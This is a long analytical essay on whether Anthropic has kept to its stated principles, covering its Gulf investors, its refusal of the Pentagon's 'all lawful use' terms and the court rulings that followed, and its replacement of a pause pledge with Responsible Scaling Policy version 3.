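The refusal probably cost Anthropic very little. The proceeds were to go to FTX's customers, and Anthropic's founders could reject buyers but weren't running the sale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Anthropic also wasn't refusing Gulf money in general, since the biggest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares that month was a company linked to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund. So the episode is poor evidence that Anthropic once followed a stricter principle and then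 abandoned it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic had "previously ignored" Middle Eastern sovereign wealth in its fundraising. On September 2, 2025, Anthropic (2025) named the Qatar Investment Authority among the significant investors in a $13 billion round. It announced the ban on Chinese-owned customers two days later.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund chaired by the Emirati national security adviser, then co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, which valued the company at $380 billion. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) listed MGX among the significant investors in a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion. Qatar's fund also invested in both rounds, and QIA (2026) described the May investment as its third in a row.

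Anthropic hasn't said how much of the company MGX holds. All the new shares sold in the February and May rounds amount to about 14% of the company, and dozens of investors divided them, so MGX probably bought a few percent at most in those rounds. On paper, shares bought in February were worth about 2.4 times as much by the end of May.

### The charge of a double standard

Two weeks before the May round, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), which argues that the United States and its allies must "stay ahead of authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party". It argues that repression has historically needed many people to carry it out, and that powerful AI may remove that need. Anthropic asks Washington to close the loopholes that let Chinese labs get American chips, to deter distillation, and to promote exports of American AI.

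The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* pointed out that the paper didn't mention Anthropic's Emirati shareholder, and described reports linking Sheikh Tahnoon, MGX's chairman, to the hacking of dissidents' phones. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi resembles China in its use of AI for surveillance. He concluded that Anthropic's arguments were more "a cynical policy position" than a sincere passion for democracy. Anthropic declined to comment.

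Anthropic's paper gives a partial answer. It focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because that is the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism", and because China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded labs close to the frontier. The Emirates can buy advanced AI but would struggle to build the best models alone. This difference is real, and someone with no stake in Anthropic might well have pointed it out.

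However, Anthropic published this reason for concentrating on China only after it had taken money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. In his 2024 essay, Amodei had written about authoritarians in general, and about preventing human rights abuses inside their countries. The paper that gives this reason widens the concern again, to "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". On its website, Anthropic likewise supports limiting the ability of authoritarian regimes in general to develop and deploy advanced AI.

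Tokson's conclusion still goes too far. If Anthropic were hostile to China only to win favour in Washington, it could have lobbied for export controls and kept its Chinese-owned customers, as its competitors did. Instead, it gave up some revenue. But Anthropic applied the principle to its sales to Chinese companies and not to its choice of investors, and that inconsistency needs explaining.

The Intercept found internet records suggesting that MGX and G42, both controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, have set up their systems so that staff can use Claude. The records don't show what staff use it for, and it may be nothing more than drafting emails. But Anthropic justified the ban by saying that companies under authoritarian control can't refuse their governments' demands, and that reasoning seems to apply especially directly to companies controlled by the national security adviser.

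### When a collective principle is an excuse

Amodei's defence depends on the principle being a rule for everyone that he needn't follow alone. People often hold such principles without being hypocrites. A driver can vote for a congestion charge and keep driving until it starts, because leaving one car at home doesn't clear the road. A skipper can support a fishing quota and keep fishing while rival boats deplete the stock.

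The same argument doesn't work for bribery. A construction firm that refuses to bribe officials may lose the contract to one that does, leaving the public no better off. Few people would accept this as a reason for the honest firm to start bribing. The rule against bribery is partly meant to keep people from taking part in it themselves, whereas a fishing quota exists only to protect the fish.

Anthropic's public principle looks more like the quota. Amodei had written that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, which no single company can bring about. He also told his staff that he didn't hold the other kind of principle, under which no bad person may profit from Anthropic. So, judging by his published words, he was entitled to treat the rule as collective.

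How much harm Anthropic would have prevented by refusing the money depends partly on whether the fund would have invested in a rival lab instead. Suppose that enriching an autocratic fund does harm *E*, that the fund's influence over Anthropic does harm *L*, and that a share *s* of any money Anthropic refuses would go to a rival on similar terms. Refusing then prevents (1 − *s*) × *E* + *L*. If *s* is close to 1, the first term is close to zero, because the fund gets rich anyway.

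For MGX, *s* is probably high. The fund also held stakes in OpenAI and xAI by the week Anthropic was due to list on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*. Money that Anthropic turned away could easily have gone to one of them.

But *L* doesn't depend on *s*. If Anthropic takes no Gulf money, no Gulf investor has soft power over it, whatever OpenAI and xAI do. This is the gap in Amodei's defence. Anthropic could have avoided the harm he seemed most worried about even if the other labs didn't cooperate, so the failure of a collective rule doesn't excuse that harm, and only the need for the money could.

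By July 2025, Amodei was right that nobody was going to keep American labs out of the Gulf. In May, President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's framework of detailed controls on American chip exports on the day he arrived in Riyadh, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). OpenAI had announced its Abu Dhabi data centre the same month. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) later described the Gulf states as partners in building AI infrastructure.

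The rules that had failed, though, were about chips, and Anthropic then took money. Amodei reasoned that rivals gained an advantage by building in the Gulf, so Anthropic needed to make up for it by less objectionable means. In its favour, Anthropic did less than this argument would have allowed, since the same argument would have covered a data centre in Abu Dhabi. But "others are doing something worse" is a looser excuse than "others are doing this too", because without a limit it could justify almost anything short of the worst conduct in the industry.

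### The need for the money

An exception justified by need should narrow as the need shrinks. In July 2025, Amodei could reasonably fear that richer rivals would outspend Anthropic. By May 2026, the company's run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion and it was raising $65 billion in a single round led by four American investment firms. It is hard to believe that Anthropic would have fallen off the frontier without MGX. Turning away an existing shareholder might have been awkward, but that awkwardness is an example of the soft power Amodei had warned about.

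Anthropic might answer that labs' spending on computing has grown just as fast. In August, it agreed to pay the British company Nscale $45 billion over six years for computing capacity, in one of several such contracts. With spending that high, a few billion dollars from Abu Dhabi still helps. But this argument would always apply, because a company competing at the frontier can always use more money.

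Someone who sincerely wants a collective rule keeps asking for it after breaking it, including the parts that would bind him, just as a driver who wants a congestion charge should still vote for it while he keeps driving. Anthropic has kept asking for tighter controls on China, which would affect it little now that it has stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. None of the recommendations in its May paper would restrict American labs from building or raising money in the Gulf. That omission is stronger evidence of selectivity than the investments themselves, because asking for such a rule would have been much easier than refusing the money.

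The ban on Chinese-owned customers is another problem for the defence. Those customers could go to a rival lab too, and an Anthropic executive expected some of them to. By the reasoning in the memo, Anthropic could have called for a ban that applied to all labs and kept selling until there was one. But it acted alone, and said that responsible companies "can and should" take decisive action. So within two months Anthropic treated its opposition to authoritarian AI as a matter for collective action when it came to Gulf investors, but as binding on itself when it came to Chinese-owned customers.

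Two differences between the cases might explain this. The first is that selling Claude to a company gives it a capability, whereas selling it shares gives it only money. Amodei drew this principled distinction in July, before the ban, so it deserves some weight, but it doesn't explain selling Claude to G42. The second is that refusing the Chinese customers cost Anthropic a few hundred million dollars a year, whereas refusing the Gulf investors would probably have cost it billions. Both decisions make sense if Anthropic follows the principle only when it can afford to.

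### Whether the limits have held

Amodei has set limits that outsiders can check, which is more than most labs offer. His ban on large data centres in the Gulf seems to have held so far. International Business Times' *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* describes sites in West Virginia and Norway, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports on new American ones that the investors Macquarie and GIC will fund and own. The Norwegian contract is the stronger evidence, because Anthropic is willing to build abroad and has still stayed out of the Gulf.

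Anthropic's largest agreements, with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom, are each for about five gigawatts, but its announcement in May didn't say where that capacity would be, so the evidence is incomplete. The pressure is also growing, as Silicon Valley is looking at moving some of its computing abroad and Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are bidding for it, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*.

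There is less evidence about whether the investments have been purely financial, as promised. Anthropic's announcements of the February and May rounds mention no board seat or special rights for MGX or Qatar's fund, but investors can have influence without formal rights. Outsiders can't tell whether a Gulf fund has asked for more, or whether Anthropic refused, because such a refusal would normally stay private.

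Because of the stock market listing, Anthropic can no longer stop Gulf funds from buying its shares, so a later purchase by MGX on the open market would reveal nothing about Anthropic's principles. A private sale of new shares to a Gulf fund would reveal a lot, since Anthropic could by then raise the same money elsewhere. A contract for computing in Abu Dhabi would too, since it would break a limit that Amodei set himself.

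### Scoring the two decisions

The two costly occasions here are the ban on Chinese-owned customers and the decision to take Gulf money. The refusal of Saudi buyers is best left out because it cost Anthropic almost nothing. The odds below use the 60% and 10% rates from the earlier calculation.

| Reading of the two decisions | Odds |
|---|---|
| The ban kept the principle, and Gulf money was outside it | 6 to 1 for the principle |
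| The ban kept the principle, and Gulf money broke it once | 2.7 to 1 for the principle |
| The same, but with the May 2026 round as a separate breach | 1.2 to 1 for the principle |
| One breach, and side benefits made the ban easier (30%, not 10%) | 1.1 to 1 for the incentive |

The first reading, that Amodei's defence holds in full, is too generous given the soft power he admitted. The third is too harsh if the May round only carried out the policy of July 2025, but it becomes fairer the less Anthropic needed the money. The second seems closest, but 2.7 to 1 is weak evidence, and one more clear breach, such as a large data centre in the Gulf, would be enough to bring the odds back to about even.

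## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026, Anthropic turned down a demand from the US military that its main rivals had reportedly accepted. The case is unusually informative because the labs were answering the same customer at about the same time. The penalty for refusing also put far more business at risk than Anthropic had lost by banning Chinese-owned customers.

### How the dispute went

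American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. By January 2026, its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's ordinary terms restrict more tightly. The Claude Gov terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these bans were only written terms, and Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model or stop a use it objected to.

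In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

Amodei explained the refusal in months of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, an agency can buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, and AI could turn millions of those records into individual profiles. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

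On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a status normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and keep it from working with other agencies or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from the 1950s, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* called the threats incoherent because they treated Claude as both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

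Amodei wrote on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On March 3, he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

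### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Just after the ban, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and wrote to the company that "we are very close here", even though the government was treating it as a suspected saboteur.

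The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation two to one on September 25. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it doesn't require hostile intent. The majority also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had prompted the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

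Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the president's side in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction stops it from enforcing the wider ban.

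Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk on CNBC on November 20, the day after the company's stock market debut. He complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two bans in Lin's account of the facts, which neither side disputed. Michael may have been thinking of the commercial terms under which defence contractors use Claude.

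### Use after the ban

The military kept using Claude after Trump's order, but this didn't defy the order, since the Pentagon had until the end of September to finish moving off Anthropic's models. In June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows (Fortune, 2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still moving its classified work.

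CNBC reported, and Freedom Bunker repeated, that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This is plausible, given how much classified work still ran on Claude. In late February and early March, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post also reported that the military was using the model in the Iran campaign to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. By November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used it for "war activities".

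Anthropic evidently did not object to war itself, and the government was still interested in the company's products. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that by December, Anthropic was offering its cyber model, Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud.

### OpenAI's agreement

Platformer wrote before the deadline that Google, OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use". Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract wording it published allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI amended the agreement in early March to exclude intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

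According to OpenAI's July principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its contracts allow no use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for "high-stakes automated decisions". By this description, OpenAI asked for everything Anthropic had asked for, plus the limit on automated decisions.

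Anthropic and OpenAI named the same dangers, but OpenAI left more of the decision to the government. Anthropic's bans applied even to legal uses. OpenAI's published wording on weapons depended on existing rules, some of which the Pentagon writes itself. OpenAI's July ban on surveillance may not cover a programme that the government has authorised, which is the same weakness as in the Emirates.

OpenAI's best argument is about enforcement. It said it would run the models in its own cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve security-cleared staff, whereas Anthropic had only a contract. A weaker rule that somebody can check may protect people better than a strict one that nobody can. But outsiders can't see whether OpenAI's checks work on classified networks.

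OpenAI also supported Anthropic's court challenge, according to Wiblin (2026), who defends Anthropic. If OpenAI had wanted only the contract, it would have had little reason to help the rival it was replacing, although every lab benefits if the government can't blacklist its suppliers.

Accepting the terms was the convenient choice for OpenAI because it brought new business, while Anthropic stood to lose business by refusing them. Since the labs faced the same demand from different positions, comparing them can't by itself show which cared more about surveillance. It does show that Anthropic had an easier way out, because it could have proposed wording like OpenAI's, kept the contract and still told the public that it had protected its red lines.

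### What the refusal could have cost

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate revenue at the time. All government contracts account for less than 1% of revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If the Pentagon had only cancelled the contract, a company might have accepted that loss in exchange for good publicity.

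The threat to Anthropic's other customers was much more serious, and its cost depends on guesses about probability. Suppose that 15% of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that also work for the Pentagon. Suppose also that Amodei saw a 50% chance that Hegseth would carry out his threat, and a 50% chance that the courts would then let it stand. The expected loss would be:

- contractors: $14 billion × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $525 million a year
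- the contract itself: $100 million a year

The total is $625 million, or about 4.5% of revenue. The inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the share were 30% and the courts offered no protection, the loss would be $2.2 billion a year, or 16% of revenue.

In the worst case, Hegseth would have managed to stop every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both do business with the Pentagon, and they supply much of Anthropic's computing and sell Claude to their own customers, so the company might not have survived. A small chance of that should matter more to an executive than the whole $200 million.

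The actual damage seems to have been smaller. The Justice Department told the California court that the label wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it described "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

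Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The figure deserves some skepticism, because Anthropic is suing and a large loss helps its case. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all, though lawyers put almost every imaginable risk into a prospectus.

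### Gains, and what Anthropic could foresee

Anthropic's revenue then grew faster than before. Its annual run rate passed $47 billion by late May, whereas its earlier pace of tenfold growth a year would have taken it to about $27 billion. In November, it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, so the label can't have worried investors much.

Some of the extra $20 billion may have come from people who admired the refusal. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days of the ban. But even ten million new subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in only $2.4 billion a year. Most of the rest presumably came from businesses, which tend to choose a model because it writes good code.

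The effect on hiring is harder to estimate. Good AI researchers can choose between employers, and some joined Anthropic because of its stated limits. If the company had dropped those limits, it might have lost staff it couldn't easily replace. Avoiding that risk was a real gain from refusing, but the risk existed only because those employees believed in the principle.

These later gains don't show why Anthropic refused, because the test depends on what a lab could foresee when it decided. By February 26, Amodei could expect some public sympathy. Platformer noted that week that few issues poll better than limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He could also see that a sales increase of about 5% would cover the middle estimate above, and that Anthropic was growing by about that much each week. But the president and the defence secretary were threatening to cut Anthropic off from much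 of the economy, and its competitors were ready to take its place.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the clash was predictable. In his view, no government would tolerate a private company that built something as powerful as nuclear weapons and then set conditions on its use. He meant this as a criticism of Anthropic's naivety, but if he is right, Anthropic should have expected a harsh response, which makes its refusal look less like a marketing decision.

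The history of the two bans also counts in Anthropic's favour. They were in its Pentagon terms before the dispute, and it defended them in private emails from December, with no audience to impress. But Amodei published a long essay about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and gave an interview on the subject in February, during the talks. By the deadline he had said so much in public that giving in would have been embarrassing, so even a company that cared only about its reputation might have held out.

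How much the refusal says about the principle depends on how often such a company would have refused:

| Chance that a lab guided by its incentive would refuse | Odds from this decision |
|---|---|
| 10%, as in the earlier calculation | 6 to 1 for the principle |
| 30%, allowing for goodwill and staff | 2 to 1 for the principle |
| 50%, if the gains were easy to foresee | 1.2 to 1 for the principle |

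The middle row seems about right, mainly because Anthropic turned down the kind of compromise that OpenAI accepted. That support is modest and specific to government abuses. In the same month, Anthropic took money from an Abu Dhabi state fund and loosened its safety policy, so one brave decision doesn't establish how it treats its other principles.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Amodei had argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, but he refused the Pentagon's terms. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said of AI safety advocates in general that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, asked whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military.

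Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, answered them in March. He had called for more government oversight of AI for years and didn't think he was being inconsistent. In his view, people can support a way of making decisions and still object to a decision it produces. Someone may want cities to control zoning but dislike a mayor who blocks all new housing, or want a fire chief to have the power to close streets but object if the chief demands bribes to let people through.

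Wiblin also thinks his critics treat a complicated question as a single scale from less government control to more. Supporting safety rules for training AI models doesn't commit anyone to supporting a demand to drop a ban on mass surveillance. He adds that a government convinced it faced something like private nuclear weapons would regulate the whole industry rather than punish one company and offer its rivals looser terms.

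His reply shows that the two views are compatible, but that doesn't establish much. If a company accepts the government's authority only when it likes the outcome, its support for democratic control makes no difference to what it does. The fire chief example also favors his argument, because taking bribes is a crime, while Hegseth was asking for uses that Congress had left legal. A fairer comparison would be a chief who closes a street for a reason a shopkeeper thinks is mistaken. The shopkeeper may complain, but he has to respect the closure.

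Luckey's worry also has some basis in how Anthropic's terms worked. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This appears to conflict with Amodei's statement that his company had never objected to particular military operations. Anthropic was then the only lab whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, so in the short term its refusal could have worked as a veto by unelected people.

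A supplier who turns down a contract isn't overruling the government. A shopkeeper has to respect a fire chief's closure order, but he doesn't have to sell the chief his van. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Wiblin also thinks that ending the contract would have been reasonable, but that it was undemocratic to try to ruin a company for refusing to work on something it opposed.

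Voters and their representatives had probably not decided anything, either. Platformer pointed out that no federal statute deals with autonomous weapons, so "all lawful use" allowed whatever Congress had never considered. The demand came from the Pentagon's purchasing policy. Wiblin cites a YouGov poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies that restrict military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants.

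Anthropic's response to an order it disliked but couldn't turn down like an offer is a better test of whether it defers to elected governments. In June, the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the restrictions, but it complied by disabling both models for all customers until the department lifted them. A company that respected the process but objected to its result would act this way, but so would one that wanted to avoid prosecution, so the episode is only weak evidence of principle.

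## Safety as a reason to stay at the frontier

The same week it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It argued that if a careful lab stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. This argument rests on a broader principle that a lab that cares about safety should be among those building the most capable models. The principle is hard to test because following it rarely requires a lab to give up revenue or position.

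### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

- Powerful AI is coming, whether or not any one company builds it.
- The result will be better if careful labs are among the leaders.
- Staying among the leaders takes strong models and a lot of money.

On this reasoning, a careful lab makes the world safer by building and selling strong models. Altman made much the same case before OpenAI existed, in a 2015 email to Elon Musk that became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. He wrote that AI was going to happen anyway and that someone other than Google should develop it first.

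Anthropic gave the fullest version of this argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wrote that the computing power behind the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It might have preferred slower progress, but thought it had to prepare for what it expected.

The belief that AI is coming anyway is partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI's founders acted on it, and some of OpenAI's senior researchers later left to start Anthropic, so the field gained two strong competitors that were each supposed to be the careful one. The belief may still be true. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He has a stake in this claim, but it is plausible.

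Careful labs might need to be among the leaders for two reasons. The first is research. Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to develop such models themselves to study them properly. The second is influence. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

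Neither reason settles how close to the front a lab has to be. Researchers need a strong model to study, but it needn't be the best on the market. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a lab that isn't leading, though less powerfully. He also writes that being ahead "accelerates the field", a drawback that the simple version of the argument leaves out.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a careful lab at the frontier reduces it to 9%. Suppose also that an extra year of preparation would cut the original risk by a third, or about 0.28 percentage points per month. The lab then does more harm than good if its presence brings powerful AI forward by more than 3.6 months. These numbers are invented, but some such limit exists for any lab, and no lab seems to have published an estimate of its limit.

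### What the argument would have to forbid

Without a limit, the argument that a lab should stay at the frontier for safety can justify almost any step that keeps it in front. It supported Anthropic's search for Gulf money. It can support releasing a powerful model, since sales pay for research, and also holding one back, since that avoids speeding up the race. Because the argument fits both decisions, it doesn't help predict which one a lab will make.

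To be testable, the safety argument for staying at the frontier would have to rule some things out. A lab that only needs to be near the front should say how near. If it then found itself further ahead, it should use the extra lead for safety, for instance by delaying its next model. It should also turn down steps that improve its position without adding to its research or influence. Because the argument assumes that careful development is possible, the lab should say what evidence would convince it to stop.

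Anthropic started out with something like the first of these limits. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress.

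By holding Claude back, Anthropic may have given up the market position that ChatGPT later took. But few people in 2022 could foresee how popular a chatbot would be, so the expected loss was smaller than it looks now. At least one early investor came to believe that Anthropic would always wait for a rival to release a comparable model first. Employees later described this as a priority at the time rather than a commitment. By March 2024, Anthropic was presenting its new Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals' models.

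Anthropic also said in 2023 that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, it would "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It would act as though safety might be unsolvable until it had good evidence to the contrary, but it didn't say what evidence would count. Andy Matuschak objected in his notes on *Core Views* that the document never discussed incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate.

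### The pledge to pause

In *Core Views*, Anthropic had said it planned to make commitments that outsiders could check, and it did so that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This limited the argument for staying at the frontier, since Anthropic's own rule could now cause it to fall behind.

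The rule had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its models wouldn't help novices build chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the third level, ASL-3. That meant running classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests too, and staff had to handle complaints and decide which customers to exempt. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy.

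That same month, Anthropic also narrowed the security half of the standard. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a May 14 revision meant that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that theft wasn't the main danger at this level. This may be right, but Karnofsky also writes that protecting the models against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. So Anthropic met the standard after removing a requirement it may not have been able to meet.

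### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest safeguards are now among the industry recommendations. In place of the pledge to pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, grade itself against them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

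Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left it unclear whether the risk was high. Second, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

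Some commitments to delay remain, but only for "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Version 3.4, in force since July, sets out these commitments by situation, and the last column of the table adds the downsides of a delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What a delay would cost |
|---|---|---|
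| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone | Part of its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary | Some ground while it catches up on safety |
| A close rival is careless | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause | Possibly its place at the frontier |

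The commitment in the first row is a real limit on the frontier argument, because it requires a lab with a surplus lead to use that lead for safety. But it applies only while the lead lasts. Anthropic also needs "clear evidence" that it is ahead, and rivals don't show each other their unfinished models. Karnofsky himself thinks the benefits and drawbacks of these commitments are small. The new policy leaves the decision open in the situation where the old pledge would have hurt Anthropic the most.

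### Kaplan's and Karnofsky's defence

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". His remark reflects the basic argument for staying at the frontier, which is that if one lab paused and the rest didn't, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

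Karnofsky argues that the pledge itself encouraged motivated reasoning. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Admitting that a model had crossed one would have forced a pause that he thought would badly damage the company and bring little public benefit. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

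Kunda's work makes this plausible, because people who can't change a rule may change their reading of the facts instead. But the same reasoning would count against any promise that becomes hard to keep. Doping bans give athletes a motive to hide drug use, and sports bodies respond by having someone else run the tests. Anthropic could similarly have kept the consequence for crossing a threshold and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed it. The new policy brings in outside reviewers, but they assess the risk report and can't trigger a pause.

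Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would work as a warning. Anthropic would be unable to prove its models were safe well before it could prove to others that they were dangerous, and a pause during that time would look like a false alarm. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but has little confidence that he could define them in advance. That is honest, but without a definition, nobody outside the company can tell when those circumstances have arrived.

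### The case against the change

Brittney Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. She cites a July 2024 prediction by the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher adds that when a California law began to require safety frameworks, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply instead of submitting its scaling policy. The detailed promises therefore stayed voluntary, and Anthropic dropped the most important one two months later.

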